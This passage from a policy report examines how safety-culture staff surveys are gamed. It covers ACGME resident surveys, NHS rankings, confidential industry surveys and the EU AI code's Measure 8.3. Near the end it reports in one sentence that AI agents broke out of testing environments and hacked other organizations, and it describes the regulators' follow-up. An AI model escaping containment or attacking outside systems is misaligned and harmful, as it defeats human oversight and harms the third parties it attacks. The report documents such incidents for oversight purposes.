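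A trust could also raise its score by changing who answers, though this too is only a prediction. Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure staffing levels wellbeing and engagement* reports a 49% response rate for the 2025 survey, with 766,285 people answering. A manager who sent reminders mainly to satisfied teams would be hard to catch, because every answer would be honest.

The national results show no sign of inflated scores so far. NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026) puts the average score for raising concerns at 6.37 out of 10 in 2025, down from 6.45 in 2024. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) treats that change as too small to count as a decline, but reports that none of the survey's 21 sub-scores improved. Many staff were still willing to criticize their employers. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, 71% said they would feel secure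 raising concerns about unsafe care, but only 55% were confident that their organization would address them.

Scores could be inflated at a few trusts while the national average stayed stable. The 2025 survey was also an early test, because it ran in the autumn, around the time the first tables came out, and managers had little time to see how much the answers affected their rank. By the 2026 survey, trusts had been through a year of quarterly rankings, so an unusual jump in scores at trusts just short of a better segment would be worth investigating.

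## A trainee survey that can cost a program its accreditation

A poor staff survey result at an English hospital mainly threatens its managers, but in American medical training it can also threaten the people who answered. After medical school, new doctors in the United States spend several years as residents, treating patients under supervision, and some then specialize further as fellows. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits their training programs and surveys the trainees every year. Managers don't write the questions or see individual answers. But a program's loss of accreditation can seriously harm its trainees' careers, so they have a reason to answer favorably even if no manager asks them to.

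### How answers affect accreditation

The 2023 survey went to more than 150,000 residents and fellows in over 12,000 programs, according to a letter to residents at UT Southwestern, a Texas medical center (Kazi, 2023, *It's Survey Time*). Several topics relate to safety culture, such as whether trainees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation and whether they know how to report safety events. The survey also covers teaching, supervision and working hours, which ACGME limits to 80 a week, averaged over four weeks.

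ACGME's *Resident/Fellow and Faculty Surveys* describes the results as an early warning that a program may not be meeting requirements. Programs receive a summary that compares them with national, institutional and specialty averages. They can also see trends on an online dashboard, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's notice *ACGME Resident/Fellow and Faculty Survey Data and Reports Now Available* (2026). The pressure on programs comes from the accreditor rather than from publicity, since ACGME tells trainees that any figures it publishes from the survey will not identify a program.

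In *The ACGME Resident Survey Aggregate Reports* (2009), Holt and Miller explained how their employer, ACGME, turned survey answers into warnings. They grouped 29 questions into five areas and calculated how often residents at each program gave answers that suggested a violation. A program exceeded the threshold in an area if its figure was more than one standard deviation above the average for all programs. Of 5,610 programs, 1,957 exceeded at least one threshold. About one program in six exceeded two or more, and ACGME reported only those programs to its review committees.

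Because this threshold was relative, a program's standing depended partly on how residents elsewhere answered. If problem answers about working hours average 10% across programs, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the threshold is 18% and a program at 14% is below it. If other programs then coach their residents and the average falls to 6%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold drops to 11%. The program at 14% now exceeds it, though its residents have not changed their answers. Leapfrog's hospital grades penalize candor in a similar way.

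Before settling on this method, ACGME staff estimated what percentage of residents would have to give a bad answer to each question before a review committee should worry. Their estimates averaged 27.5% for the question about raising problems without fear of intimidation or retaliation, one of the highest figures for any question, and 14.4% for the question about whether faculty spent enough time supervising.

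A bad result can lead to a warning letter, an immediate site visit or even the loss of accreditation, according to *Is the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Resident/Fellow survey* (2010), a study of surgical residents. These consequences are not automatic. AAIM's *FAQs* (2026), which the review committee for internal medicine checked for accuracy, says the committee considers how bad the result is, whether the program has had poor results before, and whether other data, including exam results and changes of leadership, point the same way. Fewer than 5% of internal medicine programs currently have a citation, a formal finding that they have broken a requirement. About 80% had at least one in the last year of the previous accreditation system, which ended in 2013.

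### False reports of working hours

The clearest evidence that residents protect their programs comes from studies of false reports of working hours. Residents log these hours during the year, separately from the annual survey, so the studies do not directly show how honestly residents answer ACGME's questions.

*Duty Hour Reporting* (Byrne, Loo and Giang, 2015) anonymously surveyed 650 residents and fellows at Loma Linda University in California, and 572 (88%) responded. Of the 549 who answered the question about false reports, 128 (23%) admitted filing them, though more than half of these said they did so rarely. When asked for the main reason, 124 gave one.

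| Main reason for a false report | Residents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program could get into trouble with ACGME | 51 | 41% |
| Fear of punishment | 34 | 27% |
| Other | 21 | 17% |
| Pressure from a supervisor | 9 | 7% |
| The program could get into trouble with the administration | 9 | 7% |

Few residents named pressure from a supervisor, which suggests that many protected their programs voluntarily. But each resident could choose only one reason, so the 7% figure may understate how common such pressure was. A resident whose director had warned that the program could lose its accreditation over violations might well have chosen the first answer.

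Many residents had broken the limits because they had too many patients or a very sick one. One resident was "perfectly willing" to stay late for patients but did not want the program to be "in jeopardy due to this". These residents thought they were right to stay late, which may have made it easier to lie about it.

First-year residents, called interns, filed false reports most often. This may be partly because they had a stricter limit. They could not work more than 16 hours at a stretch, while senior residents had a much higher limit and could stay even longer to care for a single patient. That exception may not have helped senior residents much, though, because 69% of respondents either knew of nobody who had used it or did not know what it was.

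Loma Linda may not be typical. Byrne and colleagues contrast their 23% with 43% in earlier research, citing a national survey by Drolet and colleagues (2013), *Compliance and Falsification of Duty Hours*, and a study of residents by Carpenter and colleagues. Byrne and colleagues suggest that working conditions may have improved by the time of their study, or that Loma Linda's residents may not have felt comfortable admitting violations. The national survey also found more false reporting among junior residents.

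Electronic records can reveal misreporting without residents having to admit to it. Dziorny, Orenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations compared to electronic health record*, used computer logs to reconstruct a year of shifts at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They compared the logs with residents' reports for 603 four-week periods. In 222 of these periods (37%), the logs showed more violations than the resident had reported, and in 108 (18%) they showed fewer.

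If residents had only been careless, their errors should have been more evenly balanced. But the logs don't record intent, and half of the overlong shifts they revealed ran over by about 36 minutes or less, which a tired resident could easily forget or round down. *Duty-hours monitoring revisited* (Buum, Duran-Nelson and Menk, 2013) also found more violations in parking records than in residents' reports, though some comparisons with electronic records have found no gap.

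### How honest the survey answers are

There is less evidence about the annual survey itself. For the 2010 study of surgical residents, researchers asked every general surgery program director in the country to pass on a questionnaire, and 965 residents responded. Of the respondents, 14% admitted not answering ACGME's questions truthfully, and 17% said they had been told how to answer. But only 13% of surgical residents took part. Those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, while directors who coached their residents may not have passed the questionnaire on. The 14% could also include residents who exaggerated problems. Another 19% of respondents had trouble understanding the questions, so some inaccurate answers were probably mistakes.

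The researchers concluded that ACGME should judge compliance from data on actual hours worked instead of an anonymous survey. That would help only if the data came from something like computer logs, because residents also falsify their hours reports.

Other researchers have compared residents' answers to ACGME with the answers the same residents gave their own institution. The largest gap was at Virginia Commonwealth University. *Threats to Reliability and Validity With Resident Wellness Surveying Efforts* (Appelbaum et al., 2019) compared responses there on a ten-item well-being scale that ACGME had added to its 2018 survey. Residents in 18 programs averaged 4.08 out of 5 on ACGME's survey (383 of 398 responded) and 3.69 on the university's survey a few months later (293 of 404 responded). Results were better on ACGME's survey for all ten items and in 15 of the 18 programs.

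The researchers thought differences in format most likely explained the gap. ACGME had changed one answer choice from "seldom" to "rarely" and added "not applicable" to two items. Most residents also answered the university's survey on paper, while ACGME's was online. These differences seem too small to explain the whole gap. The "not applicable" option could affect only two of the ten items, and paper and online answers to the university's survey did not differ significantly.

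Selective response cannot explain the whole gap either. By a rough calculation, the 111 residents who skipped the university's survey would have had to average about 5.1, on a scale with a maximum of 5, to raise its result to ACGME's. The remaining explanations include the time of year, coaching and a wish to make the program look good to its accreditor. ACGME had told residents that it would not use the well-being answers for accreditation, but the well-being questions came right after questions whose answers it would use. The study can't separate these explanations, and well-being is not the same as safety culture.

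A smaller study found a difference in the opposite direction. Fahy, Todd and colleagues (2010), in *How Accurate Is the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Resident*, compared how 26 surgical residents at one institution answered 15 similar questions on ACGME's survey and an internal one in 2009. Answers to only three questions differed significantly, and all three were less favorable on ACGME's survey. The researchers blamed its format, because most of its questions allowed only yes or no, while the internal survey had a five-point scale. A resident who thinks faculty spend a middling amount of time teaching can choose the middle of a scale but may have to answer no to a yes/no question. With only 26 residents, the study could have missed smaller differences in either direction.

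Question wording may also have contributed to an early dispute over working hours. ACGME reported that only 5% of residencies had violated its standards in 2003–04, but a Harvard study of interns contradicted this (American Medical News, 2006). According to Inside Higher Ed, the Harvard group had asked open-ended questions about work and sleep, while ACGME had asked directly how often residents worked more than 30 hours in a row. Residents could easily tell that ACGME's question was about a violation. The two figures also measured different things. ACGME cited only institutions that were not in "substantial compliance", so some interns could exceed the limits at an institution that passed.

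### Explaining a question and steering the answer

Appelbaum and colleagues write that program directors may not coach residents to give favorable answers, though many meet with residents to explain the survey's purpose. AAIM tells directors that they should encourage residents to answer honestly and can act as a "translator" of the survey's terms. Residents must say, for example, whether "non-physician obligations" compromise their education. The term means tasks such as moving patients around the hospital or drawing routine blood samples, which are acceptable if done occasionally but not routinely.

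A resident who counts all paperwork as a non-physician obligation might report a violation where there is none, and explaining the question would make the answer more accurate. But directors have more reason to correct misunderstandings that hurt their program than those that help it, so their explanations can raise the score even if everything they say is true. AAIM's *UME/GME Program Resources* offers slides that explain the questions. The review committee has checked these slides, but directors can edit them.

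Kazi's letter is a mild example of framing, since it doesn't tell residents how to answer. In it, Kazi tells them that the program has "generally done well in the survey" and has worked to fix two weaknesses. Kazi also lists things to think about, including whether they can raise concerns without retribution, and asks anyone with an unresolved problem to get in touch directly. The request might get a problem solved sooner, or it might keep a complaint off the survey.

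In a thread titled *ACGME SURVEY* on an online forum for medical trainees, an anonymous contributor wrote that program leaders had responded to disappointing answers about supervision by explaining that a supervisor did not have to be in the same room or on the same floor. The contributor also said that an auditor had told residents which answers would bring closer scrutiny. This anecdote is unverified. The leaders' explanation may have been correct, but telling residents which answers are risky is closer to steering, because it does not help them describe their program accurately.

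The most direct evidence is a 2020 essay, *This Year I Lied*, in which Goettler, a surgeon who had directed a residency program at East Carolina University, admits lying on every question of the survey and suggesting that colleagues and residents "also lie". Goettler had previously urged residents to be honest, but changed course after the program received several citations, including one based on survey results about its "environment of inquiry", a term that ACGME had not defined. The program had excellent exam results, and Goettler believed that honest answers were putting it at risk. The essay documents one director's attempt at gaming, but does not show how many residents followed the advice.

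British universities work under stricter rules. Their final-year students answer a national survey whose published results feed into league tables. The Office for Students' guidance on the survey forbids staff to explain what the questions mean or to suggest that negative answers could make a degree look bad to employers. Its *National Student Survey 2026* (2025) adds that any influence is judged by how students perceive it, not by what staff intended. The regulator can withhold a course's results if the influence could have materially affected them, though it normally asks the university to investigate itself first.

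AAIM's explanatory slides would break these rules. But the British survey's designers tested whether students understood the questions, whereas many residents found ACGME's questions confusing, so ACGME could not simply stop program directors from explaining them. It could put the definitions in the survey itself, so that every resident would read the same explanation.

### ACGME's safeguards

ACGME promises trainees that it will not link their names to their answers or show individual answers in its reports. It also withholds reports from programs with fewer than four trainees, though it may later combine several years of their results. These protections make retaliation harder, but in a program with four residents a director may still guess who complained. Confidentiality also doesn't address the motive that residents at Loma Linda named most often, because a resident who complains anonymously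 still has to train in the program if ACGME penalizes it.

At least 70% of a program's trainees must complete the survey. A program that falls short gets no report, and ACGME flags it to the review committee. The rule limits selective response but still allows some. If eight of a program's 20 residents think they cannot safely raise concerns and six of them skip the survey, the program still reaches 70%, but the share of respondents reporting a problem falls from 40% to 14%. At Virginia's 96% response rate, selective response could have changed the results much less.

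ACGME discloses the survey's topics but not its questions, and provides no samples. This makes answers harder to rehearse, but programs can still learn much of what the survey contains. Holt and Miller printed all 29 questions then in use, and trainees take the survey every year and can describe it to others. ACGME also publishes a guide that links survey items to its requirements. Knowing the topics can lead to real improvement, for example if a program teaches its residents how to report safety events. But a program that does not know exactly what residents were asked may struggle to work out what to fix.

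The strongest safeguard is probably the review committee's use of other evidence before it acts. This protects a program from a few angry residents or a misunderstood question, and it limits what a director can gain by coaching. AAIM also cites research that found lower exam results at programs with poor survey results, which suggests that the answers still partly reflect program quality. But a committee is most likely to look closely at a program after something has flagged it, so a program whose residents all hide the same problem may escape attention.

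This safeguard also does little for honesty if residents don't know about it or don't believe in it. At Network Rail, many staff had overestimated how much a reported injury would hurt their ranking, and something similar may happen in medical training. *Current Attitudes Toward the ACGME and Its Role*, by Weida, Jardine and colleagues, describes a 2015 discussion among 28 residents and fellows who sat on ACGME's review committees. The panel thought many other residents saw ACGME as punitive, and that a better understanding of its role would make survey answers more honest. The panelists knew of no direct effort by ACGME to reach residents, who mostly heard about it from other trainees, faculty and program directors. A similar problem could affect staff surveys at AI developers if employees thought candid answers would harm their company.

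## Culture results shared in confidence

Keeping results confidential removes the pressure of publicity but may leave other pressures in place. ACGME does not publish any training program's survey results, for example, but residents still have a reason to flatter their programs because the accreditor can act on their answers. Like AHRQ's hospital database, four arrangements in other industries compare organizations without publishing each one's result. Supporters argue that people are more candid when a bad result cannot embarrass them in public.

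| Arrangement | Who collects the data | Who sees an organization's own result | What the public sees | What can follow from a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear peer reviews | An industry institute | The institute and the plant's owner | No reports on individual plants | A formal call to improve, and pressure from other companies |
| British banking survey, 2016–2022 | A voluntary industry body | The industry body and the firm's board | Industry averages and the range of scores, without names | Questions for the firm's leaders, but no penalty |
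| Australian risk culture survey | The financial regulator | The regulator and the firm | Averages and anonymous comparisons | A change in how the regulator supervises the firm |
| Norwegian offshore survey | A contractor working for the safety regulator | The facility | Industry-wide results | Action by the company; the data also help the regulator plan supervision |

### Peer reviews of nuclear plants

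The US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plants fund it, and its teams of experienced operators inspect them. INPO also collects data on equipment, power output and events. Companies can use a private digital platform to compare a plant's reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). When a review or the data show a large enough gap, INPO issues a written "area for improvement".

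INPO has no legal powers, so its influence depends on its members. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the member companies oversee INPO but also gave it the authority to press any one of them to change. They had good reason to, because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The blogger Devanney points out that a federal liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, had in effect made the plants each other's insurers.

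Claims Journal (2010) attributed INPO's success to private but highly critical reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment. It reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time over the previous three years. These figures are weak evidence that confidentiality works, because running time measures reliability rather than candor and much else changed in the industry over those 30 years.

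A private rating can still matter a great deal to the people who receive it. In a 2012 thread on NukeWorker, an online forum for plant workers, one contributor wrote that staff mentioned their plant's INPO rating more than any other measure of its standing. Another wrote that a good rating lowers a plant's insurance premiums and keeps regulators away. Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

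An anecdote and a blogger's opinion are not enough to show how much a rating changes an insurance premium, and it is unclear whether companies tie executives' pay to ratings. The evidence that chief executives put pressure on each other is better. Michael Morris, who chaired the company that owned the Cook plant in Michigan, told Claims Journal that chief executives' involvement was "the key to the success of INPO".

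These stakes give a plant a reason to look better than it is during a review, for example by putting its strongest crew on shift. This is a prediction from the incentives, not a documented case. Reviewers who have run plants should be hard to fool, and INPO also monitors plants between visits.

### A staff survey for British bank boards

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission recommended that Britain's banks create a professional body to raise their standards. The Banking Standards Board opened in April 2015 and became the Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) in 2021. Membership was voluntary. The board surveyed staff each year from 2016 to 2022, usually at 20 to 30 firms, and between 34% and 42% of those invited responded, according to an FSCB data guide.

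The survey had 36 core statements, such as "I feel comfortable challenging a decision made by my manager." Staff chose one of five answers for each, and the FSCB converted these into a score from 0 to 100. If everyone at a firm chose the middle answer, the firm scored 50.

The FSCB discarded responses from anyone who strongly agreed with all 36 statements or strongly disagreed with all of them. Some statements praised the firm and others criticized it, so nobody reading carefully would answer that way. This check would catch staff who ticked "strongly agree" throughout to please a manager, but not staff who gave the flattering answer each time.

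It also weighted answers by the size of each department, which limits the effect of selective response. Suppose a bank has 1,000 people in its branches and 1,000 in IT. If 600 branch staff answer and average 80, while 200 IT staff answer and average 60, the simple average is 75. Weighted by headcount, the score is 70. But weighting does not help when critics within each department stay silent.

Boards received their own firm's results and saw how it compared with its peers. The FSCB provided a comparison only if enough firms qualified, at first seven and later five, so that no one could work out a single firm's score. For *Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation*, Beunza and Rahanjam (2023) interviewed 15 people, including FSCB staff, its board members and executives at member firms. One interviewee recalled having to convince firms that the survey would not lead to league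 tables.

Even so, managers inside the banks paid close attention to rank. An executive at a member firm described checking which quarter of the industry the firm fell into and comparing its divisions. Human resources executives would then tell a weak division, "you look relatively bad." A division head who heard this had a reason to coach staff before the next survey. The interviews contain no mention of coaching, but the interviewers mainly asked people close to the FSCB what had worked, so they were unlikely to hear of any.

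### Surveys for regulators in Australia and Norway

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, runs its own survey of risk culture. It tried the survey on ten insurers in early 2021 and later extended it to 18 banks and 33 other firms. Libatique (2022), in *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services*, reported that the survey went to more than 230,000 employees in all.

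Each of the ten insurers in the pilot received a detailed report, and APRA compared them on ten aspects of risk culture, such as whether people challenge decisions. The public saw only charts that did not name the firms. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* reports that 62% of the insurers' staff responded, but that 20% of respondents failed an "attention check", a question meant to identify people who were not reading properly. APRA excluded their answers, which left usable responses from only about half the workforce. At the banks, the failure rate was 6% to 7%.

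The results affect firms even though the public cannot see who scored badly. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* explains that the regulator uses them, alongside other evidence, to plan its supervision of each firm. APRA says the survey alone is not enough to judge a firm's culture, which limits what a firm could gain by inflating its score.

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has surveyed oil and gas workers every two years since 2001. Everyone on a facility during the survey period can take part, online or on paper. In 2017, workers put paper forms in a sealed box that went directly to an outside research institute. The regulator, then called Petroleumstilsynet, promised in its notice *Infoskriv om RNNP spørreskjemaundersøkelse* (2017) that each facility would see its own results beside those of similar facilities, and that other companies would not see its results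 without consent.

In 2025, any facility with more than 25 responses was due to get its own report, as was any contractor, according to Havtil's *RNNP Spørreskjemakartleggingen 2025* (2025). The public report covers the industry as a whole. The survey is part of a wider program that also tracks accidents, near misses and maintenance. Havtil's *What do we know about the risk level in the petroleum sector* says the regulator uses the program's data to plan supervision and new rules.

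One statement in the survey measures whether workers feel pressure not to report injuries or other incidents that may "mess up the statistics". Havtil (2026) lists it among the statements that improved most between 2023 and 2025. The overall improvement is harder to judge because the report gives the number of improved safety statements, out of 39, as 14 in one place and 6 in another.

### Evidence on candor

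None of this evidence clearly shows whether keeping a firm's score confidential makes its staff more candid. The three surveys protected individual employees as well as their organizations, so candid answers could be due more to personal anonymity than to the secrecy of the firm's score. A regulator could separate the two effects by telling staff at randomly chosen firms that their firm's result would be published, then comparing their answers with those at other firms.

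Response rates do not suggest that publication drives respondents away. An estimated 26% of Norwegian offshore workers responded in 2025, based on working hours, and the British banks' highest response rate was 42%. In Australia, 42% responded at the five largest banks and 59% at the others. England's NHS staff survey, which feeds into public rankings of named hospitals, had a 49% response rate in 2025. Differences between the industries could explain these figures.

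Staff's willingness to criticize their employers is better evidence. The Financial Services Culture Board reported that in 2018 and 2019, around a quarter of British bank employees who had wanted to raise a concern in the previous year had not done so. Most said they had feared that speaking up would count against them or that nothing would happen. Of those who did speak up, about four in ten felt that nobody took their concern seriously.

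Australian bank staff were also less positive than their executives. Three quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less likely to agree. Executives were also eight percentage points more positive than ordinary employees about whether people felt safe to speak up. APRA would have received a more favourable account if it had relied on attestations from executives.

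In Norway, the 2017 survey showed safety culture getting worse even though the indicators for major accidents were improving. Havtil's *RNNP* describes follow-up interviews by the regulator in which workers worried that recent changes had increased risk. Serious injuries had also risen. If workers or managers had been inflating the answers, this decline would have been less likely to appear.

Some of the survey answers are also consistent with other records. Wainwright, the FSCB's head of data science, compared its survey scores with customer complaints and a measure of how close each bank was to default. Banks where staff were less afraid to raise concerns tended to have fewer complaints, and banks where staff respected the risk and compliance functions tended to be further from default. However, the analysis covered few firms, mostly large ones, and the FSCB had an interest in showing that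 its survey worked. Early results from a joint project with the Bank of England, which had data on more firms, were similar, but the project ended when the FSCB closed.

APRA reports a "clear correlation" at most of the banks between the survey results and what APRA's supervisors already knew, but gives no figures. The correlation suggests that many staff answered honestly, but it also means that the survey often identified weaknesses supervisors had already found.

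The Norwegian evidence on maintenance is mixed. According to Havtil, more than 40% of workers said in 2025 that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Company data supported their complaint, showing that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities had nearly doubled in a year. But the workers' answers had improved slightly since 2023, so the survey results did not worsen as the backlog grew.

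Confidential surveys can therefore produce unflattering and informative answers, but it is still unproven that publishing the results would have distorted them. NHS staff also criticize their employers, even though each organization's results are public. The medical residents in Virginia answered ACGME's survey more favorably than their own university's. This gives some reason to suspect that the power to punish distorts answers more than publicity does, though the two surveys also differed in other ways.

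### Why the British body closed

The FSCB announced in January 2023 that it would close. It was solvent but not confident that its income would last through the year (Financial Services Culture Board, 2023). The board did not say in its closing statement why its income was uncertain, but participation in the survey had been falling. The number of firms dropped from 31 in 2020 to 23 in 2022, and the number of staff invited dropped from about 195,000 in 2019 to 122,000.

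Several of the largest banks had stopped taking part. Barclays and Citi last did the survey in 2019, and NatWest and Santander in 2020, though HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide continued to the end. Banks could skip the survey without giving up membership, and none of this shows that a bank left because of a poor score.

The Lending Standards Board, a similar British body, closed for reasons that are easier to trace. It oversaw how banks treated business borrowers, and shut in October 2025 after the largest banks withdrew. The Intermediary's *Lending Standards Board to close, removing independent lending protection for SMEs* (2025) reports that those banks thought the regulator's new Consumer Duty, a set of rules on treating customers well, was enough. Financial Institutions News' *LSB closes after 15 years of independent oversight in financial services* adds that economic pressure and the political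 push for deregulation then made it harder for other firms to justify staying.

The FSCB's members may have reasoned in the same way, but that is a guess. Both closures show that a voluntary scheme lasts only as long as the organizations it assesses are willing to pay for it. Even a scheme with accurate findings can therefore lose its funding, and that risk could tempt the people running it to soften their criticism, though nobody has shown that the FSCB did so.

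INPO is also voluntary in theory, but a nuclear company has much more to lose by leaving than a British bank, which lost a private report if it stopped taking part in the banking scheme. If Devanney is right about insurance, a plant could hardly operate without INPO membership.

Departures can also distort the published average. Suppose five banks of equal size score 50, 60, 70, 70 and 75, for an average of 65. If the lowest scorer leaves, the average rises to about 69 although no bank has improved. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell this from progress, and because each bank's results are private, outsiders cannot check whether the weak banks were the ones that left.

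### A body that members can ignore

The FSCB described its job as showing firms their own culture rather than setting standards for them. It could tell a board that staff were afraid to speak up, but it could not make the board act.

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of staff who believed that senior leaders meant what they said rose from 62% to 73%, and the share who thought leaders took responsibility rose from 58% to 68%. The FSCB linked these gains partly to new rules that made senior managers personally accountable to regulators. Scores for putting customers first rose in 2017 but barely moved for the next five years.

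The evidence is too thin to conclude that culture improved mainly where a regulator was pushing. Leaders may have found it easier to change how they dealt with staff than how the bank dealt with customers. Changes in which banks took part could also have moved the averages. When the FSCB closed, the FCA's *Statement on wind-up of FSCB* credited it with helping the industry make "huge strides" on culture, but the regulator agreed that the job was not done.

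### What the public cannot check

The FSCB left its industry data in a public archive, which shows the highest and lowest scores for each question but not which banks they belong to. A customer choosing a bank, or a job applicant worried about bullying, therefore can't use the data to judge a particular bank. A bank with the worst score could also have advertised its FSCB membership as a sign of good intentions, though there is no evidence that one did.

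INPO's records are hard to obtain even through freedom-of-information law. When someone requested several of its reports on events at plants, the NRC consulted INPO, which said that the reports it had shared with the agency were confidential commercial information (NRC, 2019). People living near a plant can look up its NRC indicators but not INPO's peer review, so they would not know if the indicators were green and the review was scathing.

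Regulators can make up for some of this. APRA can compare a bank's survey results with its own inspection findings and ask the board to explain any differences. In Norway, unions and employers sit on the forum that works with Havtil on the survey, so workers' representatives have a say in how the survey is run even though the public cannot see results for individual facilities.

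## Staff surveys and reporting channels in Europe's code for AI developers

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lets companies choose the questions in their staff surveys, whereas the British banking board and the Australian and Norwegian regulators chose the questions that firms' staff answered. A company can offer the EU's regulator a good survey result as evidence of a "healthy risk culture", the code's term for something close to safety culture. It can also cite heavy use of its internal reporting channel, and it does not have to make either piece of evidence public.

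### The text of Measure 8.3

The code dates from July 2025 and helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks.

In Measure 8.3, companies that sign the code commit to "promote a healthy risk culture". They must take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure then gives seven examples of indicators of a healthy culture:

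1. Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
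5. Staff "actively" use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The measure joins its examples with "and/or", so a developer can use some and leave out others. A company that never surveys its staff does not break the measure for that reason alone.

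Under Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for risk, a developer that adopts all the arrangements described is presumed to have complied. Measure 8.3 has no such presumption, so a good survey result is evidence of compliance but doesn't establish it. The measure also doesn't specify who should run the survey, what to ask, how many staff must respond or what share of them must be comfortable raising concerns.

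### Who signed and what the regulator can do

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta is not on the list and had said it would not sign, according to Kroet (2025).

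Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission says this gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies must still obey the Act but can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta is one of these other companies, so it has no commitment under Measure 8.3.

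The Act itself does not require culture surveys. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. A developer would not break the law merely by getting a poor survey result, but the result could help the regulator argue that the developer was neglecting these duties.

The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

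The AI Office's power to demand documents is probably its most useful one for overseeing safety culture. The code commits companies to keep track of their risk processes and key decisions so that they can prove on request that they follow the code. The AI Office could therefore ask for a survey's questions, response rate and results. Companies don't have to publish any of these, because the code only commits them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

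The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. A company that invents survey answers therefore risks a fine, but one that accurately reports the results of a badly designed survey runs much less risk.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

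Its first serious test concerns incidents from that summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and hacked other organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes they had made to their risk assessment and safety practices. Neither public account mentions staff surveys or internal reporting channels.

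*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by December 6 the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. Since the incidents are far more serious than a doubtful survey question, the AI Office may not examine any company's culture indicators for a long time.

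### Raising the survey score

A developer could improve its survey result in several ways without becoming safer. The ways described here are predictions based on the measure's wording and on experience in other industries, not documented conduct by an AI developer.

The simplest way to game a staff survey is to choose an easy question. Many employees might agree with "I am comfortable raising concerns with my manager" while doubting that anyone could delay a release. Fewer might agree with "I could argue against releasing a model without harming my career." Either statement would fit the code's wording, because both are about comfort in raising concerns. The yes/no questions put to American surgical residents suggest that a survey's format can also change its results, though there is no sign that anyone chose the format for that reason.

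A company could also time its survey to get better results. Staff may feel more comfortable raising concerns a month after a successful release than in the last week before one, when an objection could hold up hundreds of colleagues. The evidence for this is weaker, because timing was only one possible reason for the gap between the two surveys of medical residents in Virginia.

Briefing staff just before the survey would probably be the most effective way to raise survey scores, partly because it is often legitimate. The survey is supposed to find whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the reporting channels and understand the framework, and a briefing can quickly improve the last two. Suppose 50% of staff are comfortable raising concerns, 60% know the channels and 40% understand the framework, for an average of 50%. After a half-hour briefing, 95% know the channels and 85%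 understand the framework. The average rises to 77%, though no more people are comfortable raising concerns than before. Reporting only the average would be gaming because it would hide that lack of change, but the briefing itself is not gaming, since staff have learned something useful.

A briefing could also remind staff how a bad result might hurt the company. One director of an American medical training program admitted suggesting to residents that they lie. AI developers' staff may give favorable answers without any prompting, since many own shares in the company and would lose money if a regulator restricted its models.

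### Who answers and who has left

A company can also get a flattering result because of who responds. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 600 are comfortable raising concerns and 400 are not. If 70% of the comfortable staff and 30% of the others respond, 420 of the 540 respondents, or 78%, will be comfortable raising concerns, compared with 60% of all employees.

The response rate in this example is 54%, which is higher than in England's NHS staff survey and would not look suspicious. But 460 people did not answer. Based on the survey alone, the true share of comfortable staff could be anywhere from 42%, if all of those people were uncomfortable, to 88%, if all of them were comfortable.

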